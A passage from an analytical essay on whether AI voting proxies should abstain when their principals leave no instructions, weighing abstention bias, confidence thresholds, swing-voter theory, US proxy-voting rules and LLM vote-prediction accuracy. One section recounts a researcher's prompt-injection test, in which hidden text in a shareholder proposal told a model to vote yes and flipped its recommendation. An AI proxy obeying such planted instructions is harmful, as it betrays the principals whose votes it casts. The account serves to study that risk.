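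Both sides could be right about different places, because the bias formula applies to turnout too. If turnout rises from 70% to 80% and support for one party is ten percentage points higher among the new voters than the old ones, that party gains 1.25 points, because the new voters make up an eighth of the total. A researcher could easily miss a change that small, and most elections aren't close enough for it to matter.

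Proxies that abstain by default can leave out far more people than that. With 60% of members silent, the same ten-point difference moves the result by 6 points. So even solid evidence that turnout makes little difference in national elections wouldn't show that default abstention is harmless. People also choose between parties in national elections, and each party bundles many issues. Silent people may lean left on one issue and right on another, as Berinsky's two examples show, and these differences can partly cancel out in a party vote. They don't cancel out when a proxy votes on one proposal at a time.

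### How a confidence threshold chooses whom to leave out

So far the silent people have kept quiet by themselves. An AI proxy adds a step, because it can guess what a principal would want and abstain when it isn't sure. Suppose a developer sets a confidence threshold of 75%:

1. The proxy reads whatever its principal has left, such as stated views and past votes.
2. It estimates the probability that she would vote yes on the new issue.
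3. If the estimate is 75% or more, it votes yes. If it is 25% or less, it votes no. Anywhere in between, it abstains.

A proxy that abstains for lack of instructions will abstain most often for people who left the least evidence of what they wanted, because an estimate based on very little evidence should stay close to where it started. This happens even though the rule seems cautious and is the same for everyone.

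A simple model shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the proxy starts at even odds, and each past vote has a 60% chance of pointing towards the principal's real view on the new issue, independently of the others. Each past vote pointing to yes then multiplies the odds of a yes by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4), and each one pointing to no divides them by 1.5. To reach a 75% estimate, or odds of three to one, the proxy needs at least three more past votes pointing one way than the other, since 1.5² is only 2.25 and 1.5³ is about 3.4.

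| Past votes on record | How often the proxy votes | How often it abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Never | Always |
| 3 | 28% | 72% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 21 | 78% | 22% |
| 31 | 85% | 15% |

A member with only two past votes gets no vote on the new issue, however strongly she feels about it. If newer members have shorter records and different opinions, as in the first table, the threshold will favour long-standing members, though nobody intended this.

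People with unusual views have a different problem. When a member's past votes give no clue to her opinion on the new issue, the proxy still abstains 45% of the time with a record of 11 votes. Half of the votes it does cast for her are wrong, because it interprets her record as it would a typical member's.

A member whose opinions run against the usual pattern fares worse. Suppose each of her past votes correctly predicts her position only 40% of the time. With 11 votes on record and no threshold, the proxy would vote correctly 75% of the time for a typical member and 25% of the time for her. With the threshold, its accuracy on the votes it casts rises to 84% for the typical member but falls to 16% for her, because the proxy is more likely to be wrong about her when it is more confident.

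### What abstaining classifiers did to different groups

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in real systems in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They trained models on five image and text datasets and let each model abstain when its confidence fell below a threshold. One task was to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It will then do badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, including those not yet diagnosed.

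Abstaining raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but its effect on the group with the lowest accuracy varied a lot. When the task was to identify hair colour in celebrity photos, that group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more. In three others, including the X-rays, it sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell. In the fifth, the task was to judge whether one sentence followed from another. When models answered only the half of the cases they were most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

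Jones and colleagues also compared each model with an imaginary one that gave the same number of right and wrong answers but spread them across the groups at random. The real models did substantially worse for the worst group. One of their proofs helps explain why. For a broad family of symmetric distributions of confidence, raising the threshold improves accuracy for a group if the model was already right about that group more than half the time, and lowers it otherwise. Accuracy for the unusual member in the last example starts at 25%, so the threshold lowers it.

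A different training method can partly fix this problem. When Jones and colleagues trained models to do well on their worst group instead of on average, the groups' accuracies were closer before any abstention, and abstaining then improved accuracy for every group. This method needs labels that show which group each example belongs to, so an operator couldn't use it if nobody had recorded how its clients differ.

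None of these models predicted political opinions, and all predate today's language models, which can infer more from a short written profile. The numbers may therefore not apply to voting proxies, but the warning probably does, because it depends on how errors are distributed across groups. A developer who checks only average accuracy won't see that distribution.

Jones and colleagues measured accuracy on the cases that a model answered, but unequal rates of abstention, which they left for future work, also matter in voting. In a hospital, a doctor can read the X-rays that a model abstains on, and Koster and colleagues' proxy-voting software passes ambiguous items to a human reviewer. A proxy that simply abstains has no such backup, so its principal loses her vote. A developer could truthfully report that 84% of the votes its product cast were correct even if it had cast hardly any for newer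 members.

### Do people who say little care little?

Someone could accept all this evidence and still defend abstention on the grounds that people who leave no instructions mostly don't care much about the result, and that an organisation shouldn't let sixty lukewarm opinions outweigh forty strong ones. If the 24 supporters in the running example need the proposal badly, and the 38 silent opponents wouldn't much mind if it passed, letting it pass may well be the better outcome. It would then be an advantage of abstention that it shifts weight to people who gave instructions.

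This is a serious argument, but it works here only if most of the silent members are indifferent. Yes leads by eight votes. Suppose the silent members who do care split in the same proportion as the whole silent group, 22 yes to 38 no. If fewer than half of the sixty care, the proposal still passes with their votes added. If exactly half care, the count becomes 35 to 35 and the proposal fails.

People can be silent for at least four reasons, and the argument covers only some of them:

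| Reason for silence | Does the argument cover it? | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference: she doesn't mind which side wins | Yes | In private and with time to think, she still has no preference |
| Lack of time or skill: she ran out of attention or couldn't follow the proposal | No | She answers when the question comes earlier, or in plainer words |
| Unforeseen issue: nobody had thought of it when she wrote her instructions | No | Her instructions are older than the proposal, and clients who wrote at length are silent too |
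| Deliberate refusal: she has a view and won't reveal it | No, unless she wants no vote cast for her | She answers anonymously but not under her name |

Some people have no view to represent. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* opens with a message from a respondent who had said they didn't know whether to keep the federal estate tax, and was later asked again without a "don't know" option. The respondent called their second answer "forced and therefore invalid". A proxy that voted for this person would be making up a preference. But the reason they gave was that they knew very little about the tax, which is different from not caring about it. They might have cared a great deal once someone explained what it does.

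The ballot studies are the clearest evidence that some voters stay silent for lack of time or energy. How much a voter cares about a statewide proposition can't depend on how many local contests come before it, so indifference alone can't explain the extra blanks further down the ballot. Fatigue probably silences weak opinions first, since voters with strong feelings would keep going. But someone who would have voted on a proposition at position ten still has an interest in the outcome when it appears at position twenty.

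The argument is weakest on unforeseen issues. If a question didn't exist when the principal wrote her instructions, her silence isn't evidence of how much she cares about it. Koster and colleagues observed that high-stakes ballot items are often novel, so a proxy may lack instructions on the votes whose results its principals would care about most.

People who deliberately refuse to give instructions can also have strong feelings about the issue. On Berinsky's account, the hidden opponents of school integration thought they would be worse off if they revealed their view. A confidential proxy might hear from more of these people than an interviewer did, while an organisation that publishes every vote might hear from fewer. Some principals refuse because they want to stay out of the decision, for example as a matter of conscience. A principal who tells her proxy this has given an instruction,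 and the proxy follows it by abstaining.

Appointing a proxy takes more effort than doing nothing, so it is some evidence that a client isn't indifferent. The evidence isn't strong, because people also appoint proxies for other reasons. For example, Cardano holders have to delegate their votes before they can withdraw their rewards, and many may have no interest in voting.

An operator could find out more by asking a random sample of its silent clients which way they lean, how much they would mind losing, and why they left no instruction. In the organisation of 10,000, replies from 400 of the 6,000 silent members would be enough to estimate their support for the proposal to within about five percentage points. That would usually be precise enough to show that abstention reverses the result, because it does so if fewer than about 43% of them are in favour, and the true figure is 37%.

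Getting 400 replies would be hard. At the response rate of a commercial phone poll, around 7%, the operator would have to contact about 5,700 people, nearly the whole silent group. A client's own proxy should get a higher response rate than a stranger on the phone, but the clients who reply would probably still be the more engaged ones. The operator would have to work out whether the rest agree with them.

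## The case for abstention as the safe default

An operator that can't find out what its silent clients want may accept that abstaining isn't neutral and still think it's the safest choice for its proxies. It could argue that the proxies have no authority to vote, that better-informed members should decide, that a wrong vote does more damage than a missing one, or that the law allows proxies to abstain.

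### Speaking for someone who hasn't spoken

A proxy has no vote of its own. If a principal asked it only to oppose a rent increase, it has no more right than a stranger to decide her position on bicycle racks. Where an organisation publishes how each member voted, a wrong guess also attributes to her an opinion she doesn't hold. Even a correct guess reveals a view she may have preferred to keep private.

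Everyone agrees that a proxy should stay within its authority, but a general instruction like "represent me" leaves the extent of that authority unclear. It could mean "pass on the views I've given you" or "use your judgement where I haven't given you any". A flat owner who signs a slip letting her neighbour vote for her probably means the second. Suppose the residents' meeting unexpectedly votes on selling the garden. If the neighbour has heard her praise that garden for years but abstains because she never mentioned a sale, the owner has good reason to be annoyed.

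In US investment law, broad discretion over a client's portfolio can imply authority to vote, and the SEC (2019) treats that authority as a responsibility unless the adviser and client have agreed to narrow it. But the adviser has to vote in the client's best interest, and can do so without claiming that the client shares its opinions. Casting an inferred vote on someone's behalf is more personal, because it implies that she would have chosen the same way. The law therefore supports treating "represent me" as permission to use judgement, but it doesn't clearly support guessing at someone's politics.

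A secret ballot removes most of the worry about attributing views to people, and an organisation that publishes votes could mark some of them as a proxy's estimate. A recorded abstention can also misrepresent a member, because it suggests that she considered the question and took neither side, even if she would have strongly opposed the proposal. At Tesla, an abstention even counted a shareholder who liked the xAI investment as an opponent of it.

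Still, a principal may reasonably mind a wrong vote more than she would value a right one. Give a right vote a value of 1, a wrong vote a value of −*w* and an abstention a value of 0. If the proxy's best guess has a probability *r* of being right, voting is worth *r* − *w*(1 − *r*), so it beats abstaining when:

*r* > *w* / (1 + *w*)

If a wrong vote is exactly as bad as a right vote is good, *w* is 1 and the proxy should vote whenever its guess is more likely right than wrong. A confidence threshold of 75% makes sense only if a wrong vote is three times as bad as a right one is good, and a threshold of 90% only if it is nine times as bad. A local politician who leaves her vote with an assistant might accept those ratios, but they seem far too high for a private member's vote on bicycle racks.

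A developer that sets one threshold for all users makes this judgement for them. It could instead ask each user at sign-up how much they would mind a wrong vote, which takes far less of their attention than asking about every proposal.

### When uninformed voters should leave it to others

Some people abstain because they think others know better. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) showed that abstaining for this reason can be the best choice even for someone who has a preference and can vote without effort or expense.

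Suppose three neighbours are deciding whether to replace a shared boiler. They all want to replace it if it's failing and keep it if it's sound. Ann, a heating engineer, has inspected it and knows which it is. Ben and Cara haven't, but they think there is a 90% chance that it's sound. A coin toss settles ties. If Cara abstains, Ben's options are:

| What Ben does | Boiler is sound (90%) | Boiler is failing (10%) | Chance of the right decision |
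|---|---|---|---|
| Votes to keep it | Right | Coin toss | 95% |
| Votes to replace it | Coin toss | Right | 55% |
| Abstains | Right | Right | 100% |

Ben is 90% sure the boiler is sound, but he does worse by voting to keep it than by abstaining. Ann is the only one who has looked at the boiler. If it's sound, she also votes to keep it, so Ben's vote changes nothing. If it's failing, his vote cancels hers. His vote therefore matters only when it is a mistake. If Cara also votes to keep the boiler, she and Ben outvote Ann, and the decision is right 90% of the time.

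The name comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions. When companies bid for an oil lease, each using its own estimate of how much oil there is, the highest bidder has usually overestimated it. A sensible bidder allows for this by asking what must be true if her bid wins. A voter should likewise ask what must be true if her vote decides the election.

But in the full model, not all uninformed voters abstain. Some voters are partisans, who support the same candidate whatever the facts, and uninformed voters do best by first cancelling out any partisan advantage. Feddersen and Pesendorfer give an example in which 36% of voters always back one candidate, 28% always back the other, and the remaining 36% want whichever candidate suits the circumstances. About a tenth of this last group knows which one that is.

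In every hundred voters, about 36 are partisans of one candidate, 28 are partisans of the other, 32 are open-minded but uninformed, and four are informed. About eight of the uninformed voters should vote for the candidate with fewer partisans, which brings both sides to 36, and the other 24 should abstain so that the four informed voters decide the result. If all 32 abstained, the informed voters could raise the weaker side only from 28 to 32, and the side with 36 partisans would win whether or not it had the better candidate. A proxy that always abstains when it's uninformed would get this wrong, even though the theory behind its policy is sound.

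Marco Battaglini, Rebecca Morton and Thomas Palfrey tested the model in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009). They varied the number of voters, how much they knew, the share of partisans and the initial odds that each option was right. Turnout, margins of victory and the quality of the groups' decisions all came close to the model's predictions. Uninformed participants tended to offset the partisans' votes, though by less than the model predicts, and individual behaviour varied considerably. According to the working-paper version, the results clearly reject the idea that people naively vote on their own information alone.

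These experiments are good evidence that people can recognise when to leave a decision to others. But the experimenters controlled the distribution of preferences, including the number of partisans. A voting proxy has to work out whether the other voters want what its principal wants.

Unlike Ben, most proxies also know something about the question. *Information and Voting* (McMurray 2009) models voters who share a goal but have information of varying quality. The least informed still abstain, but a substantial fraction of the others keep voting even when there are very many experts, because their combined information is useful. A proxy with modest evidence might be among those who should vote.

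The philosopher Jason Brennan (not the Brennan of Brennan and Sayre-McCord) reaches a similar conclusion from ethics. In *Polluting the Polls* (2009), he argues that citizens have no duty to vote, but that those who vote should have good reason to think their votes serve the common good. People who would vote badly should abstain. He compares bad voting to pollution, where each person's contribution is negligible but people should still avoid joining in a collective harm when doing so is not much of a burden.

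Brennan's argument that bad voters should abstain fits a developer with thousands of proxies better than it fits one careless citizen, because the developer's contribution isn't negligible. But Brennan's concern is whether voters understand what is good for everyone, while a proxy casting an inferred vote needs to know what one person would choose. It might be unable to predict whether a new tax would work and still have plenty of evidence that its principal supports the tax. And unlike a bad voter who takes Brennan's advice, a proxy that abstains gives up someone else's vote.

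### Deferring to people who want something else

The three neighbours have common values, meaning they want the same thing and disagree only because Ann knows more about the boiler. With private values, people want different things, so the argument for deferring to Ann no longer holds.

Say the neighbours are now voting on whether to turn the garden into parking spaces. Ann wants the parking. Ben is away, and his proxy thinks there is a 70% chance that he would object. Cara abstains again. If the proxy also abstains, the parking goes ahead, and there is a 30% chance that this is what Ben wants. If the proxy votes no, a coin toss decides, and Ben has a 50% chance of getting what he wants.

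Ben should have abstained on the boiler, but the proxy in this example should vote, even though it is less sure of its guess than he was. Ann's vote on the boiler contained information that Ben needed, while her vote on the parking shows only that she wants parking. If the proxy's vote cancels hers, that is probably because the two neighbours disagree, which is a good reason to hold a vote.

The running example has the same problem. The forty members who left instructions know what they want, but they have no special knowledge of what the other sixty want. Deferring to the forty gives the silent members a result that most of them would have voted against.

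The results change when facts matter to everyone but push people in opposite directions. For example, learning that a new road would bring heavy traffic might lead shopkeepers to support it and parents to oppose it. Kim and Fey (2005) studied elections of this kind and found that one type of voter can suffer the swing voter's curse, but the election no longer reliably picks the candidate most voters would want if they knew the facts. In some equilibria, a candidate whom only a minority prefers almost surely wins, and as many as two-thirds of voters can end up dissatisfied.

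In many votes, the voters share only some of their aims. Shareholders voting on a takeover mostly want a good price, so one who hasn't studied the offer might sensibly leave the decision to those who have. Their aims differ more when they vote on political donations. A proxy can justify deferring if it knows who the better-informed voters are and has reason to think they share its principal's aims. But a proxy that knows nothing about its principal can't know whether she shares theirs.

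### One mistake, repeated thousands of times

One model casting thousands of votes can make the same mistake in all of them, whereas the mistakes of many people voting by guesswork partly cancel out. This is a better reason for caution than the chance that any single guess is wrong.

Take the organisation of 10,000 again, where one developer's proxies act for 4,500 silent members, and suppose the proxies are 90% accurate on average. If each proxy had a separate 10% chance of voting the wrong way, the errors would usually be spread so evenly that the proposal would fail, as it would with faithful votes, in all but about 1 in 30,000 cases. If the model instead had a 10% chance of misreading the proposal, perhaps by taking a fee increase for a cut, and reversing all 4,500 votes, the proposal would pass one time in ten.

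Whether abstaining would be safer depends on what the silent members want. The next table compares the original example with one where the silent members favour the proposal by the same margin as everyone else.

| How the 4,500 would vote | Proxies vote faithfully | Proxies abstain | Model reverses every vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,650 yes, 2,850 no | Fails, 4,050 to 4,450 | Passes, 2,400 to 1,600 | Passes, 5,250 to 3,250 |
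| 2,700 yes, 1,800 no | Passes, 5,100 to 3,400 | Passes, 2,400 to 1,600 | Fails, 4,200 to 4,300 |

If the silent members agree with the specified ones, abstaining always gives the right result, while inferring gives the wrong one whenever the model misreads the proposal. If the silent members lean the other way, abstaining always gives the wrong result, while inferring does so only 10% of the time. The risk of shared errors is therefore a good reason to abstain only if the operator has reason to expect the two groups to agree.

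Other people can also cause a proxy's mistakes deliberately. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, a political scientist describes adding text to a shareholder proposal, invisible to people but readable by his model. The text included an instruction to vote in favour and made-up claims about which large investors supported the proposal, and the model changed its recommendation from no to yes. He reports that advanced models often notice this trick and object to it, but that he found an attack that worked in only about ten minutes.

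He also tried making visible changes to the proposals. Most of these did not change the positions of the model he had told to follow ISS's principles, but it reversed its position on a proposal about Disney's diversity programmes after he added a section calling the subject a priority for institutional investors. He admits that such a section would look out of place in a real proposal. He is more worried about a future in which three AI systems cast 80% of proxy votes, since companies and activists could then write their proposals to suit three models instead of persuading shareholders.

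An abstaining proxy seems immune to all this, because nobody can trick it into voting yes. But an attacker might want it to abstain. Suppose the sixty proxies in the running example would have voted exactly as their principals wanted, so that the proposal was going to fail 46 to 54. Someone who wants it to pass could do any of the following:

| What the attacker achieves | Proxies affected | Result |
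|---|---|---|
| Turns no votes into yes votes | 5 | Passes, 51 to 49 |
| Turns no votes into abstentions | 9 | Passes, 46 to 45 |
| Makes all sixty abstain | 60 | Passes, 24 to 16 |

Under a votes-cast majority, making a proxy abstain shifts the margin half as much as reversing its vote, because it takes a vote away from one side without adding one to the other. An attacker who relies on abstentions therefore has to affect nearly twice as many proxies, but this may be much easier. If proxies abstain when they are unsure, a vaguely worded proposal could be enough, and vague wording looks like poor drafting rather than an attack. If they abstain on anything their instructions don't cover, the attacker only has to raise a subject that nobody has thought about.

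Under an absolute-majority rule, an attacker who wants to defeat a proposal gains exactly as much from an abstention as from a reversed vote, because either one removes a yes vote.

An organisation is also easier to take over if its proxies predictably abstain. If 60 of 100 proxies abstain on every new proposal, someone who controls 21 votes can pass one even if the other 19 all vote against it. If everyone voted, they would need 51. This is a particular risk for a DAO with a large treasury, because people can buy the votes they need.

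Inference is still vulnerable to manipulation. Proxies that vote only on explicit instructions are less exposed to hidden text, although they must still read a proposal to see whether an instruction covers it. But if an attacker benefits from abstentions, an operator that abstains on every suspicious proposal does what the attacker wants. It would be better to raise the alarm, as the prominent member of Indexed Finance did.

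### What US investment law allows

For a long time, American investment advisers thought they had a duty to vote on nearly everything. In his January 2026 speech, published by the SEC as *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, Brian Daly traces this belief to a 1988 letter in which the Department of Labor treated voting as part of managing a pension plan's shares. In the 2017 season alone, funds cast more than 7.6 million votes, and the average fund voted on 1,504 proposals at US companies, according to industry group figures cited by the SEC.

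Regulators never required advisers to vote every time. Daly quotes a 2003 SEC release that accepted that not voting can be in a client's interest when voting costs more than the expected benefit. In 2019 the SEC said that an adviser and client might, for example, agree to skip votes that would require hiring a translator or travelling abroad, votes that would stop the client from earning money by lending out its shares, or votes unlikely to have a material effect on the value of the investment.

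Daly, speaking for himself and not for the Commission, went further and said that not voting makes sense for many managers who choose shares by formula. He also said that managers of index funds should consider whether taking positions on company policy fits a mandate to track an index. But he thought managers who pick companies on their merits should generally vote on fundamental matters, and that it would be unusual for an activist or private equity manager not to.

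In December 2026 the SEC adopted much of this position for passive strategies, as the law firm K&L Gates explains in *Proxy Voting Gets An Opt-Out Button* (2026). In the agency's announcement (SEC, 2026), its chairman, Paul Atkins, said an adviser could choose not to vote "as an intentional decision", provided the client agrees and the adviser discloses it properly.

None of this is official approval for abstaining because the instructions ran out, though an operator could cite it as if it were. A client who agrees in advance that her adviser won't vote has addressed every future issue, so her instructions count as specified. But when an adviser has agreed to vote and its policy doesn't cover a question, the SEC suggests that an adviser using a proxy advisory firm consider whether the question needs more analysis than usual.

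Even when the client consents, the people whose money is invested may never be asked. The client of an index fund's adviser is the fund, and its board sets the scope of the adviser's voting authority. National Law Review's *SEC Supplements Proxy Voting Guidance for Investment Advisers* (2026) therefore warns boards to take care when they consent on a fund's behalf. An AI proxy that works directly for its users could get their consent at sign-up, but that consent would mean little unless the proxy also explained how the organisation counts abstentions.

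The guidance also has a political purpose. Bloomberg's *SEC urges BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street to advise clients on proxy votes* (2026) calls it the Trump administration's latest attempt to change voting practices that, in the administration's view, have let investors push companies too far on environmental and social issues. That doesn't make it bad law, but it suggests that its supporters expect companies to act differently if big fund managers vote less.

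### Cheap votes and passive owners

The legal case for not voting rests largely on cost, and AI could remove most of that cost. In one speech, Daly asks why an adviser should vote at all if doing so takes extensive outside help, but he also expects AI agents to produce voting recommendations "pretty much, for free". An adviser with an almost free and reasonably accurate tool would need another reason to abstain, such as a client who never wanted the adviser to have opinions about how companies are run.

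The law professor Dorothy Lund offered a different reason in *The Case Against Passive Shareholder Voting* (2018). Index funds compete mainly on low fees, and rival funds that track the same index own the same shares. A manager that spends money on voting well therefore improves its rivals' returns as much as its own, so it has little reason to spend it. Lund proposed that lawmakers consider stopping passive funds from voting, so that investors with more reason to study each company would decide.

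Jill Fisch, Assaf Hamdani and Steven Davidoff Solomon replied in *The New Titans of Wall Street* (2019) that index funds also compete for savers' money with funds that pick shares. An index fund can't sell a badly run company that is in its index, so it has good reason to try to improve the company by voting and talking to its managers. Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock argued in *Index Funds and Corporate Governance* (2020) that the largest fund managers own so much of each company that they have better reasons to vote carefully than most other shareholders do.

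Lund's proposal, like the advice to Ben to leave the boiler to Ann, depends on shared interests. The remaining voters must want what the index fund's savers want. They often do, because they all gain when the company does well. But in a takeover, an activist who owns shares only in the company being bought wants the highest possible price. An index fund may own shares in both companies, so it would pay that price as well as receive it. If the fund can't vote, the activist's interests count for more.

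Keeping index funds out of voting altogether would also leave about 3% of company meetings without a quorum, according to a finding by Hu and colleagues that the SEC cites. Voting "abstain" would avoid that problem, and Daly allows that some passive managers may want a "neutral (or neutral-ish)" voting policy for this reason.

### Safe for whom?

People who call abstention the safe choice may mean that it is safe for the proxy's operator, for the principal, or for the group that has to live with the decision. It can be safe for one of them and risky for another.

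For operators, the safe choice is the one nobody can blame them for. A developer whose proxies abstain will never have to explain why it voted for something a client hated, and few clients will notice a vote it didn't cast. But whether abstaining protects the developer depends on what other people expect. Daly says that many managers who invest by formula still vote, often by following a proxy adviser's standard recommendations, because they see it as "safer" than not voting. They were worried about being accused of neglecting a duty, and a well-known firm's recommendation gave them a defense. The December 2026 guidance gives them a similar defense for not voting.

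Whether abstention is safe for a principal depends on what she fears. If she mainly fears having a view she doesn't hold recorded under her name, abstention protects her. If she is more worried about losing the garden, abstention doesn't protect her, and her proxy should vote to keep it on any reasonable evidence that she would want that. In the organisation of 10,000, a developer that abstains for its 4,500 users casts no wrong votes, but most of those users get a result they would have opposed.

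For the group, the main danger is a decision that its members would have rejected, especially one they can't undo. When a proposal needs an absolute majority to pass, abstentions help to block it. This gives the group some protection against a plan to sell its building, but it also makes it harder to approve repairs to the roof. A group that wants abstentions to protect it from rash decisions can require more yes votes in its rules for anything irreversible. A developer that sells the same proxy to many groups can't provide this protection by making the proxy abstain by default, because each group's rules determine which side abstentions help.

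## Abstaining compared with inferring, asking and mirroring

A developer that doesn't want its proxies to abstain can have them infer each silent principal's vote, ask her, or mirror the votes of the members who left instructions. In the running example, an alternative could easily produce a better result than abstention, which passes a proposal 24 to 16 that the hundred members would have rejected 46 to 54. But each alternative has risks that abstention doesn't.

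### How accurate the guesses have to be

Suppose all sixty proxies guess, and each guess has the same probability *r* of being right. On average, 22*r* of the silent members who want yes get a yes vote, and so do 38(1 − *r*) of those who want no. With the 24 instructed yes votes, the expected total is:

24 + 22*r* + 38(1 − *r*) = 62 − 16*r*

The other votes are no, so yes leads by 24 − 32*r* on average. If the guesses are coin tosses, the expected lead is eight votes, the same as with abstention. Any accuracy above 50% brings the expected lead closer to the true one, eight votes for no, but yes still leads on average until the guesses are right 75% of the time.

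| Accuracy of each guess | Expected yes | Expected no | Chance that the proposal passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54 | 46 | 82% |
| 60% | 52.4 | 47.6 | 69% |
| 70% | 50.8 | 49.2 | 53% |
| 75% | 50 | 50 | 44% |
| 80% | 49.2 | 50.8 | 34% |
| 90% | 47.6 | 52.4 | 11% |
| 95% | 46.8 | 53.2 | 2% |

Passing is the wrong result in every row, and abstention always produces it. Even coin tosses do better, but only because they sometimes overturn it by luck.

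The 75% figure is specific to this example. Let *L* be the lead among instructed votes and *D* the lead in the other direction among the silent members whose proxies guess. The guesses bring the two sides level, on average, when:

*r* = ½ × (1 + *L*/*D*)

Here *L* is 8 and *D* is 16. In the organisation of 10,000, one developer acts for 4,500 silent members and the other silent members' proxies abstain. There *L* is 800 and *D* is 1,200, so that developer's guesses must be right more than 83% of the time. If *L* is larger than *D*, even perfect guesses can't change the result.

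Condorcet's jury theorem doesn't apply to proxies that are each trying to work out a different person's opinion, so accuracy just above 50% may not be enough. As Meir and Ghalme (2025) describe the theorem in *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*, if each voter is more likely than not to support the better of two options, a large enough majority is almost certain to choose it. But if the proxies of all 6,000 silent members in the larger organisation guessed with 60% accuracy, the proposal would still pass almost every time, and it would take accuracy of around 80% for it to fail almost always. Chance affects the result less in a bigger organisation than in the table above, but that helps only if the guesses are accurate enough.

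An operator doesn't know whether its silent clients disagree with the others. If they had split 38 to 22 in favour, abstaining would always give the right result, while guesses with 60% accuracy would give the wrong one about 9% of the time. If these two splits are the only possibilities and guesses are 60% accurate, abstaining is more likely than guessing to give the right result only when the operator is at least about 77% sure that the two groups agree. With 75% accuracy, it would have to be about 98% sure.

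### What language models have achieved

In 2023 the Swiss city of Aarau let residents decide how to spend 50,000 francs of public money. In *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience*, Pournaras (2025) reports that 1,703 people voted on 33 projects, with each voter spreading ten points over at least three of them. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) gave language models survey-based profiles of voters in Aarau and in three US presidential elections, and had the models fill in ballots for them.

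Each AI ballot's score was how often it agreed with the person's own ballot when the options were compared in pairs. The average match was about 6% on the real Aarau ballot, 28% on a hypothetical version from a survey, and 84.5% in the two-way US elections. A yes-or-no proposal is more like the US elections, where the match was well above 75%. But a coin toss would match half of two-way votes, and a person's ideology is a strong predictor of her vote for president but may be much less useful for predicting whether she wants a new boiler.

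Majumdar and colleagues also tested whether AI votes could make up for abstentions. In one simulation with 252 Aarau voters, they removed the ballots of 126 people with low political engagement and had a model vote for 94 of them. The AI votes restored part of the original outcome. They reversed up to 50% more of the change caused by the abstentions than AI votes did when the absentees were chosen at random. The advantage was about 40% for people with low digital skills and 25% for people with little trust in institutions.

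However, everyone in the simulation had voted. About 88% of Aarau's 14,310 eligible voters stayed away, and the experiment can't show whether a model would have guessed their votes equally well. Majumdar and colleagues were also interested only in people who want to take part but face barriers. They excluded people who abstain deliberately, who might not want an AI to vote for them.

Aarau's counting method, equal shares, probably helped too. It gives each voter control of an equal part of the budget, and cheap projects can win with little support. The winners were therefore hard to displace, and 84% of them still won even when 80% of voters abstained. By contrast, a few votes can reverse the result of a single yes-or-no proposal.

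The language models in that study included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o Mini and DeepSeek R1, which are old by 2026 standards. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the votes of nearly 11,000 Americans in the same three elections. Accuracy was still only about 85%. The models in the two studies received different information, so the results aren't directly comparable. But if a small model and a much more capable one do about equally well, the limit may be how much a short profile reveals about a person. Qi and colleagues also excluded nonvoters, who most resemble silent principals.

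In *DAO-AI* (2025), an AI agent's simulated votes in online organisations matched the final outcome about 93% of the time. This figure measures agreement with the winning side, so it is little evidence of how well the agent would represent any particular member. In the running example, a proxy system that voted yes for all sixty silent members would match the outcome but misrepresent 38 of them.

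### Errors that lean one way

The break-even calculation assumes that proxies are as likely to mistake a yes for a no as the reverse. At 85% accuracy, they would get nine of the sixty votes wrong. If that assumption held, no would lead by about three votes on average. But if all nine errors turned a no into a yes, the proposal would pass 55 to 45, and that ten-vote lead would be further from the truth than the eight-vote yes lead under abstention.

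Five errors of this kind are enough to pass the proposal, 51 to 49. If every error favours yes, the proxies need to get at least 56 of the sixty votes right, an accuracy of more than 93%, to produce the correct result. The result will be correct however bad the guesses are if every error favours no. An operator can't tell from an average accuracy figure which of these situations applies.

Qi and colleagues found one-sided errors in real data. Even when about 85% of individual predictions were correct, the predicted vote share of some demographic groups was wrong by ten percentage points or more. If the silent members mostly belonged to such a group, a ten-point error in favour of yes would add six yes votes, and the proposal would pass 52 to 48.

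The obvious remedies didn't work reliably. Asking the model about the same voter several times and taking the most common answer removes random variation, but not mistakes the model makes every time. Adding an instruction to be fair could double a group's error. Removing information from the profiles had mixed effects. Removing gender cut the largest error for a gender group by 42% for Claude and 22% for Llama, and removing education cut Claude's largest error for an education group by 64%. But removing race raised the average error across racial groups by more than 40%.

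*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) found a similar distortion when it tested a language model as a source of voting advice for Germans. The model recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of respondents, while a comparison based on experts' ratings of the parties recommended it to 20%, and 15% said they had voted for it. Advice doesn't have to match how people vote, and for just over half of respondents, the party the model recommended was closer to their views on three major issues than the party they had voted for. Still, a proxy that turned these recommendations into votes would give the AfD nearly twice the support it had.

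In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), AI copies of individual people were too ideologically consistent. They showed a stronger link between being conservative and opposing regulation than real people did. Conservatives who favour a particular regulation therefore all risk having their proxies vote against it.

An operator can look for this kind of lean by hiding the forty known instructions, letting the model guess them, and counting the errors in each direction. If the model predicts 30 yes votes where there were 24, the operator should distrust its guesses for everyone else. This test wouldn't catch a lean that affects only the silent members, but it takes very little work.

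### When the voting rule carries weight forward

Some voting rules give people more weight after they have been on the losing side, so that a minority sometimes gets its way. Abstaining can have an odd effect under these rules, because they may count an absent member as dissatisfied.

Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, simulated 20 voters, 14 in a majority group and six in a minority, who chose among five options in each of 50 rounds. One of the rules they tested, Perpetual Consensus, gives every voter a starting weight of 1 and adds 1 each round. It then subtracts a total equal to the number of voters, split equally among those who approved the winning option. If ten voters approve the winner in the first round, each loses 2, so they end the round with a weight of 0 while everyone else has 2.

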